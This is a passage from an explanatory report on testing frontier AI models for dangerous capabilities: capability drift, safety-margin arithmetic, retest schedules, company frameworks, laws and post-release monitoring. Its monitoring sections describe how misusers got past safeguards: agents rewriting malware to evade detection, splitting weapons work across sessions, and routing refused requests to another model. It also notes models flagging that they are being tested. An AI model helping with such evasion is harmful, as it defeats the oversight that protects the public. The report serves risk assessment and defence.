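Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. However, the trial left out obstacles that a real project would face, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and let participants do each task separately.

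### What developers report about browsing

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. *Section 2*, part of the online digest of the April 2026 system card, describes a trial of Mythos Preview on virology protocols. The control group earned an average of 27% of the marks, and participants with the model working as an agent earned 68%. Participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. A protocol with several critical failures would presumably not work as written, even if it earned much higher marks than the control group's.

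Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, so a reader of a new system card should check how old the latest trial is.

In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that participants in its human-run biology tests generally had web search and research tools switched on. They used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Experts who tried to misuse it rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which meant the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. This scale takes the web into account, but each expert had to imagine working without the model, whereas a trial with a control group measures how people do without it.

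The same card reports three automated tests relevant to known biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 0.221, and 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests. In reporting the results, it does not say which sites, if any, were blocked or compare scores with and without search, so readers cannot tell how much search improved the scores.

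Other developers run knowledge tests closed-book. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve open models on several biology tests, and each model answers the knowledge questions in a single reply without tools. A model like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance* could appear safe under this protocol. The protocol also makes comparisons with people on the Virology Capabilities Test uneven, because the human experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

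OpenAI matched the conditions better when it tested ChatGPT agent's factual accuracy. Since the agent can always browse, OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could browse too. A biology test could also give both models browsing access.

Scores from tests with search matter less for a release decision once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, so the safeguards apply regardless of how much search adds to the models' capabilities. The scores could matter more for the next threshold up, and for smaller or filtered models that would fall below the current threshold on a closed-book test.

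### A control group that goes out of date

Both February trials tried to keep AI summaries out of their control groups' web searches, so these groups did not search the way most people now do. Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbots at the network level, though four of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional use of AI tools.

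Blocking AI summaries in search results makes sense for measuring the total effect of AI. But a real novice who types a question into a search engine may now get an answer written by a model. If testers leave the summaries on, the control group also gets AI help, and the trial measures only what the new model adds to the AI that everyone already has.

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion if they confuse a new model's gain over today's search tools with AI's total gain over the old web. Suppose the success rate on some task is 10% with the old web, 30% with a search engine that includes AI, and 35% with the newest model. The newest model adds 5 percentage points to what people have today, while AI as a whole has added 25. Four successive models that each add 5 points would raise success by 20 points in total, even though each release looks minor.

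OpenAI's High threshold avoids this by comparing a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. That baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year, since websites change and fewer people work without AI. A test with three groups would be more informative: one with AI blocked, one with the ordinary web including its AI features, and one with the tested model as well. The difference between the last two groups would show how much a release adds, and the difference between the first and the last would show how much AI helps novices in total.

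### Information or hands-on skill

Researchers disagree about whether a lack of information or a lack of hands-on skill stops novices from doing dangerous biology. A model that can find and explain information would remove much of the first barrier, but a model that only writes text would help less with hands-on skill, however well it searches.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence for skill. More than 90% of participants in each group failed the central sequence, although the models used in the trial did well on biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants with models lost confidence in them over the eight weeks, while those without grew more convinced that models would have helped. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) interviewed practising scientists, many of whom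 doubted that AI could match skills that depend on sight, touch and smell. One said that planning a whole experiment requires knowing how the particular laboratory is laid out. These opinions concern the tools available at the time.

The first evidence that access to information matters comes from the computer trial, in which novices with only the web got about 5% of the answers right and novices with models sometimes beat experts. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without human partners on three computer tasks that combine biology and software, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on every task. The agents did better when published knowledge was enough than when a task needed new reasoning, so more documents would not remove every obstacle, even for computer tasks.

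The laboratory results also give some support to the information side. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge healthy cells from a mentor, yet 55% of novices with only web access succeeded. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the models often gave wrong information about which sequences and materials to use. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such errors. A trial with those systems might therefore find more uplift, even if the participants were no more skilled at lab work.

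A novice may also lack the judgement to tell good advice from bad. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model offered over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later work. Search could help a novice check claims, but only if the novice knows which ones to doubt.

On this evidence, the obstacle depends on the task, and models help most with work that people can do on a computer. That may change after a model's release. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality that guides a user's hands and tools that automate experiments, both of which could make the same model more useful in the laboratory.

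## Setting a safety margin and deciding when to test again

A model has to score far enough below the threshold that, despite capability drift, the model will still be below the threshold at the next test.

### Adding up the margin

A developer can write the condition for release as a sum:

*measured score + elicitation gap + expected drift + sampling error < threshold score*

The threshold score is the test result the developer chose in advance to represent the capability threshold, as OpenAI does for its automated tests. The measured score should come from the strongest combination of tools, documents and token budget that the tester tried. The expected drift includes only the change expected before the next test.

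Take again the invented model that scored 30% on a set of hacking tasks, with an elicitation gap of 10 points and a drift of 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month if it comes evenly. Suppose the test has 200 tasks and the threshold score is 50%. The allowance for sampling error is:

*1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 5.3 points*

The factor 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that random error lowered the score by more than the margin. It is smaller than the usual 1.96 because only errors that make the score too low matter here.

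| Term | Next test in six months | Next test in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Elicitation gap | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Expected drift | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Sampling error | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Total | 52.8 | 49.1 |

With six months between tests, the total is over 50, and the developer should not release the model without stronger safeguards. Testing every three months brings the total just under 50. Each further halving of the interval lowers the total by less, and testing every six weeks would take off only another 1.9 points.

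Using 800 tasks instead of 200 would also help a little, reducing the sampling error to 2.7 points and the six-month total to 50.2, which is still too high. Better elicitation would not lower the total if the tester had estimated the gap correctly, but it is worth doing because it replaces part of the estimate with a more reliable measurement.

The drift term has to cover the time between tests plus the time the developer needs to run the next test and act on the result. If the test takes a month to run and new safeguards take another month to install, a three-month interval requires five months of drift, or 6.3 points. That raises the total to 51.6, so the model no longer passes.

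The sum also treats the gap and the drift as known. Suppose the tester's estimates are typically wrong by 4 points for the gap and 3 for the drift, and that these errors are independent of each other and of the sampling error. The allowance for error then grows to:

*1.645 × √(3.2² + 4² + 3²) ≈ 9.8 points*

That brings the three-month total to about 53.5. A developer who uses best guesses for the gap and drift and allows only for sampling error will be too optimistic.

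### Which terms have evidence behind them

A standard statistical formula gives the sampling error, but it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the dangerous work they represent, which is rarely true.

Testers can measure part of the elicitation gap by trying another scaffold or a larger token budget and seeing whether the score rises. But results differ so much between models, as Starace found with scaffolds, that a figure from one model doesn't reliably predict the figure for the next. Testers also find only the improvements they think to try, so they have to use judgement to estimate the rest of the gap.

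Drift has the least evidence. To measure it, someone has to keep a model's weights and rerun them as tools and documents change, and few people have published such results. Drift may also come in jumps, such as the one Wijayadi and colleagues saw when they gave GPT-5.6 the patched programs. An average monthly rate hides these jumps, so a cautious developer might allow for the largest one seen so far instead.

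Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had used rough predictions instead. The revised policy replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how scaling and new research would change the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

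That objection to the sum above is valid, but it also applies to a vague standard, where the problem is harder to see. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Outsiders can dispute an estimate of 10 points more easily than that phrase.

Anthropic also learned that frequent testing can make tests worse. Its first policy required a full round every three months, and one round finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the invented example, halving the interval reduces drift by 3.75 points. If hurried testers measured 26% where careful ones would have measured 30%, and still assumed a gap of 10 points, their total would be 4 points too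 low, an error larger than the reduction in drift.

### What the companies have promised

The October 2024 policy had two triggers for a new round of testing. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The other, which directly addressed drift, was six months of accumulated improvements to finished models. The current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has neither trigger.

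Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models and includes capability test results, though the company's policy does not require rerunning each test. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. A new scaffold that makes an old model more capable does not trigger a separate analysis, so it may not be covered until the next Risk Report. Anthropic wants each report to stay applicable for several months, which requires some allowance for capability gains in that time, but the policy does not set one.

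If a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic has to discuss this in the Risk Report, along with whether it meets the safety standard it recommends for the whole industry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do. For known biological and chemical weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling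 Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, rather than at fixed intervals. For a model already in use, the trigger can be letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding significant new features. OpenAI also watches for better scaffolds and elicitation techniques, and reassesses its tests "as needed".

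This leaves a gap, because an attacker could use a powerful browsing tool whether it comes from OpenAI or a customer. The framework may require a new test if OpenAI adds the tool to its own product. But when a customer publishes an equally powerful one for the same model, the deployment hasn't changed, so a new test depends on OpenAI noticing the tool and judging it important.

At the Critical level, the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI began taking precautions more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, which led it to monitor all use of the model with tools. It had previously required this monitoring only for training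 and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It plans to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the sum above. The February 2025 version describes "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, set to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company tries to equip the model with suitable scaffolding, and can test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. When a model reaches the threshold, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

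These policies are clearest about models that have not been released. A developer can add classifiers to a released model, restrict some tools or customers, or withdraw it, but Anthropic and OpenAI have set no deadline for taking these steps. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

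### What the laws add

Companies can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for safety margins that account for both under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment, which correspond to the gap and drift terms in the sum. It does not specify how many points to allow for either.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). Under this framework, the safety margin is also a matter of judgement. For example, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

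For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its report on a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. The reason could be further training that changed the model, new integrations with OpenAI's systems that increased the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

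OpenAI lists three cases in which the six-month check need not lead to an update: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the company considers the model similarly safe or safer. The first case could exempt every released model if "capabilities" means what the weights can do alone, since that never changes after release. If the term also covers what the model can do with new tools and documents, someone has to run a test to find out whether its capabilities have changed. The second case makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, but many customers may keep using the old one.

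California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can clearly break a promise to retest every three months but can hardly break a promise to retest "as needed", so the law may give companies a reason to be vague. New York's RAISE Act also draws on company frameworks, according to GovAI.

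Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They also want companies to recheck their safeguards over time, since better scaffolds can change the threat even if the model stays the same.

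Risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the grading closest to the margin calculation, had a median score of 17%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the four areas. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For risk treatment, which includes monitoring results against thresholds set in advance, the median was 21% and the ceiling 54%. The grades cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

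### Repeating a test so that change is visible

Suppose a model scores 30% in March and 41% in September. The rise could be drift, but the tester may also have switched to a more lenient grader, fixed a broken tool or changed the time limit. To tell drift from changes to the test, the tester can run the September test in two configurations.

The fixed configuration repeats the March test exactly, with the same weights, tasks, prompts, scaffold, token budget, grader and frozen corpus with its search index. Its score should match March's apart from chance, and if it doesn't, something in the test itself has changed. The updated configuration keeps the same weights, tasks and grader, but the tester chooses the best tools, documents and budget available in September, with as much effort as in March. Only installing the newest version of the March scaffold would miss any better scaffold that has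 appeared since.

If the fixed configuration scores 32% in September and the updated one 41%, the estimate of drift is:

*drift ≈ 41 − 32 = 9 points*

Comparing the updated configuration's 41% with the March score of 30% would have given a gain of 11 points instead of 9. On 200 tasks, a 9-point gain could come from 24 tasks that the model solves only with the updated configuration and 6 that it solves only with the fixed one. The 95% range for the gain is then about 4 to 14 points. The fixed configuration's 2-point rise since March is only four tasks and may well be chance. If that rise were 10 points, the tester should look for the cause before using either score, because a fault may not affect both configurations equally.

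Some of the 9 points may also come from better elicitation methods that the tester could have used in March. To check, the tester can run the new prompts and scaffold design with only the tools and documents that were available in March. If the model then scores 36%, about 4 of the 9 points came from an elicitation gap that the first test missed, and the developer should allow for a larger gap in future calculations.

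The tester has to prepare for this at the first test by storing the weights, the software and the documents. A service that runs only on someone else's computers, such as a commercial search engine, cannot be part of the fixed configuration, because its owner may change it at any time.

### How many tasks it takes

Small tests cannot detect moderate drift. To distinguish a true score of 30% from one of 40% with different tasks in each round, an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs:

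*tasks per round ≈ (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60))² / 0.10² ≈ 356*

Using the same tasks in both rounds reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard in one round is usually hard in the other. If the model newly solves 15% of the tasks and newly fails 5%, its score rises 10 points, and the formula for paired results from the cyber tests gives about 155 tasks. If it newly solves 20% and newly fails 10%, the score rises by the same amount, but the tester needs about 233 tasks.

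Most cyber tests are much smaller. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a 10-point rise means solving four more. Even if the model solved four new tasks and still solved all the earlier ones, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Drift is harder to detect over shorter intervals because there is less of it. The invented model gains 3.75 points in three months, and detecting a rise from 30% to 33.75% with separate sets of tasks would take about 2,400 tasks in each round. A single round on the schedule that allowed the developer to release the model will therefore probably miss the drift. Comparing each round with the one at release, as well as with the previous one, helps because small rises can add up to a detectable one. Frequent rounds also produce more false alarms. Four independent comparisons a year at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one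 false alarm.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that nothing has changed. To decide about safeguards, the tester should recalculate the sum with the new score and its sampling error and check whether the total is still below the threshold.

### Cost, leaks and released weights

Repeated tests are expensive, especially when they need specialists or a laboratory. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators already had too little time for one round. But not every model needs the same schedule. A tester can rearrange the sum to find how long a result lasts:

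*months until the next test = (threshold − score − gap − sampling error) / monthly drift*

For the model that scored 30%, this gives (50 − 30 − 10 − 5.3)/1.25, or 3.7 months. A model that scored 5% would have 26 months, though assuming a steady rate of drift is unreliable over that long a period. Once a developer treats a model as above a threshold, it no longer needs to test for that threshold and can spend the money on testing for the next one up.

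Testers can also save money by running cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. OpenAI uses slower studies, such as laboratory work, to check the findings of its automated tests. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

Another objection to retesting is that each round gives the tasks another chance to leak. A tester with 400 private tasks could replace 100 of them each time and measure change on the 300 that remain. If the updated configuration does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, the old answers may have leaked, or the new tasks may be harder. The fixed configuration can help distinguish these explanations because it searches only a frozen corpus and cannot find answers that appeared online later. If it does equally well on both sets, a leak is more likely.

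Neither remedy helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model. The drift term then has to cover the whole time that people might use the model. At 15 points a year, drift over three years is 45 points, which brings the invented model's total to about 90, against a threshold of 50. Even a model that scored zero would fail, because the gap and the drift alone add up to 55. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which could raise the total further.

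The figure of 15 points a year may be a guess, and drift may level off at some point, but a developer who relies on either claim has to show it is true before publishing the weights. Later tests of a published model are still useful because they can warn defenders and help the developer decide whether to publish the next model.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The margin calculation supports only the first, which needs an expiry date because it depends on current tools and documents.

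For the invented model, the developer could write in March that the model cannot reach 50% on the hacking tasks with any tools likely to exist before the end of June. The case would list the measured score, the estimates of the gap and the drift, and the events that would end it early, such as a new scaffold that raises the score of a similar model by 10 points. If the developer missed the June test, the case would lapse and stronger safeguards would be due, even without any sign of danger. The developer would be responsible for renewing the case, and outsiders would not have to show that it had become false.

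Suppose the September test is the next one anyone runs, and the model scores 41%. That is still below 50%, but adding the 10-point gap, three months of drift and the sampling error brings the total to about 60%. The developer can then no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. To keep the model in use, they have to show that classifiers, access controls and monitoring would stop an attacker, which requires different tests.

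Anthropic made a similar change for AI research. By February 2026, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for a test to show that the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

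A developer under commercial pressure may change its case to suit the result. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that many kept phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause. Outsiders can check a revision more easily if the developer publishes both versions and the evidence that led to the change. Anthropic keeps a change log for its policy and plans to commission an outside review about once a year, though the reviewers will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

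When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. A developer could publish these conditions at release and say how it would respond to each. One condition should be evidence from real use, since a confirmed attack with the model's help would disprove the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, regardless of when the next test is due.

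## Monitoring capability and use after release

Monitoring shows what users get out of a model, including with setups no tester thought of, while a repeated test covers only the tools and documents its testers chose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on the misuse of Claude, describes suspected Russian spies who had automated most of their work with AI agents. When a security product detected their malware, the agents rewrote it until nothing detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the skill packages that drove the agents. Testers could have built a similar setup before release, but only if they had thought of it.

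### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program, often a small model, that reads requests and outputs and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. It can also read tool calls and their results, even when the tool runs on the customer's computer, because the scaffold has to send the results back to the model as text through the developer's servers. The classifier can block an exchange or flag it for staff, who see only the flagged exchanges.

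Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others:

*correct flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*false flags ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000*

Only about one flag in 106 is real. If the developer blocks everything the classifier flags, about 10,000 legitimate requests fail each day.

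Classifiers also miss projects whose individual steps look harmless. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. In a fraud case, an app studio used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that customers thought they were talking to humans.

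### Summaries of usage

Because a classifier looks only for dangers that someone has already defined, developers can also summarize usage to find uses nobody expected. To protect privacy, the developer can have a model describe each conversation without names or other identifying details. A program then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes, but not the conversations.

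The most useful summaries for tracking capability drift would describe the system around the model: which tools users connect, how many tokens a session uses, and how often the task appears to succeed. If 15% of real coding sessions use more tokens than the test allowed, the test's token budget was probably too small.

Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it can also discard the activity of a single dangerous user. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people using a model. One account that Anthropic investigated resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of these customers used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

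### Investigations of misuse

Investigators can find patterns that a classifier misses by reading an account's conversations together and looking for related accounts. Very few people at the developer should have this access, since it exposes users' private text.

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, so it would have passed a test based on this case. Anthropic still investigated, partly because the work was planned for a military research institute.

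The request had come from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its content by using a zero-data-retention service, whose provider does not keep customers' text. Its developers had also built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so a test of Claude alone could not have measured what the two models could do together.

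Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days, and Anthropic later found that the research had continued and that Claude had helped edit the results. The case shows that users had a more capable system than the one in which the request was blocked, though it doesn't show that Claude was more capable than its test scores suggested.

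Investigators can also search for activity that no classifier has flagged. A 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some were dual-use.

Logs record what users ask for, but not what they do with the answers. Anthropic could tell that the Yemeni group's rocket test had apparently failed because the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group had also built simulation software that worked offline without Claude, so its later work may not appear in Anthropic's logs.

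The findings can improve the next round of tests. Alongside its September report, Anthropic's red team developed new evaluations of conventional weapons development and of finding people from fragments of information.

### Incident reports

Developers, victims and outside researchers can all report incidents. Victims can report an attack even when the model's developer has no logs of the attacker's use, though they may not know which model the attacker used, or whether one was involved.

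Companies' public misuse reports are useful for spotting trends. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. But it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so readers cannot use them to calculate how common misuse is.

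The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident defined in SB 53 involve actual harm, so the law probably would not have required Anthropic to report the chikungunya investigation.

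The EU's Code of Practice also requires monitoring after release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining when a developer must disclose a change or retest. A powerful tool that a customer adds may therefore go unreported and may not trigger a new test.

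### New scaffolds and tools

Testers can also watch for new tools without reading users' conversations. Public code repositories, research papers and security companies' reports show what attackers could add to a model, and outside researchers can see them as easily as the developer can.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) monitors attack frameworks, which are scaffolds that let a model carry out a break-in largely unaided. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named Artex as the framework getting the most attention in November and listed five others, including PentAGI. Many of these frameworks began as software for people testing their own defences. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

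A tester can download a new framework and run it with the stored weights of an older model, but the success rate alone may understate the difference the framework makes. The NCSC says that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but that the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. The test should therefore also measure how many targets the model breaks into per day and per dollar.

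Public tracking misses private scaffolds such as the one the Russian group built. It may also be biased towards clumsy tools, because current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could be harder to detect if they are designed for stealth.

### Proposals for sharing the information

Developers, cloud companies, app makers and victims each see part of what happens after a model is released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* divides this information into three kinds: how businesses integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. A developer may know that a customer has connected a laboratory database to the model without knowing what the customer's users do with it.

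*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should take the lead in monitoring AI after release, because companies have limited incentives to share information publicly and the civil-society groups that do most of the monitoring have limited capacity. It proposes that governments request specific data, combine different kinds of data and link them to particular safeguards. For example, a government could combine data showing a rise in attacks on hospitals with data on which attack frameworks people are using, then decide which protections to recommend.

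Researchers and standards bodies have made more limited proposals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reviewed the literature and held three workshops through its AI centre, CAISI. It reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy, infrastructure for sharing findings and tools for learning from usage data as unsolved problems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, added seven indicators on monitoring after release, including ones on reporting misuse, coordinating with governments and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

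Giving governments access to chats is risky because an agency that can search them for weapons research can also search them for political opponents. Governments and researchers would need to read chats only for specific investigations. For most of what capability testers need, a monthly table of the tools users connect and the number of tokens they use would be enough, since it would show whether tests still resemble real use.

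### Comparing tests with real traffic

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares test and deployment traffic to check how realistic the tests are. Reflection, which makes Beam, had another model read Beam's responses in both settings and flag those stating that Beam was being tested. If such statements are far more common during tests, the tests are probably unrealistic, and Beam's behaviour in them may not carry over to ordinary use.

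In most of Reflection's safety tests, the rate was in line with the normal rate on deployment prompts and significantly lower than for Inkling 1T, another open model. The exception was jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting one, and Reflection thinks this may help Beam resist.

Reflection acknowledges that a model can suspect a test without saying so. The baseline is also imperfect, because some real users are testing the model themselves. Beam's weights are public, so Reflection cannot see traffic from copies that other people run.

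A tester evaluating dangerous capabilities would want to compare the tools, documents and token budgets in the test with those in real use. In a hypothetical example, a developer samples 1,000 real agent sessions and finds that 220 used a kind of tool the test lacked. With the users' permission, it takes 200 harmless tasks from those sessions and runs them in the test's setup. If the model completes 70% of the tasks with the users' tools but 58% with the test's, the test understates the model's performance on that kind of work by 12 percentage points.

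The tester should rerun both conditions, because success rates from real use are hard to interpret. Users rarely say whether an answer worked, and they tend to bring tasks they expect the model to manage.

### Why a lack of observed misuse proves little

Before a developer can observe misuse, someone has to attempt it, the model has to be capable of helping, and the developer has to detect it:

*expected cases found = people who try × chance the model helps × chance of detection*

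Suppose 20 people try to misuse a model in a year, the model has a 30% chance of usefully helping each of them, and the developer detects 10% of the cases where it helps. On average, the developer would find 0.6 cases, and the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)²⁰, or about 54%. If the model could not help at all, that chance would be 100%. Finding no cases in a year would therefore less than double the odds that the model is harmless.

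Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period its report covers, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities). But these models have the company's strongest safeguards, and the general public cannot use Mythos, so the result reflects restricted access and safeguards at least as much as the models' capabilities.

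A confirmed case does not always show that the model helped much. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan bird-flu experiments. Classifiers blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

Developers could detect more misuse by reading and storing more user data, but this would reduce everyone else's privacy. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research. A hospital has good reason to want a provider that keeps no patient data, though the same arrangement helped hide the platform behind the chikungunya request. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to its most advanced biology capabilities. A developer could limit retention to the use of those capabilities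 rather than retain every customer's data.

### Models that leave no logs

Once someone runs a model's weights on their own computers, the developer cannot see requests, tool calls or usage and can no longer enforce safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

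A monitored model's abilities become available without monitoring once open-weight models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap has since widened.

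By these estimates, a developer relying on monitoring to prevent cyber misuse has about half a year before attackers can get similar ability elsewhere. The practical gap may be shorter, since attackers can fine-tune an open model and give it newer tools. In another October study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Anthropic had published a study of Firefox patches only four months earlier, using closed models.

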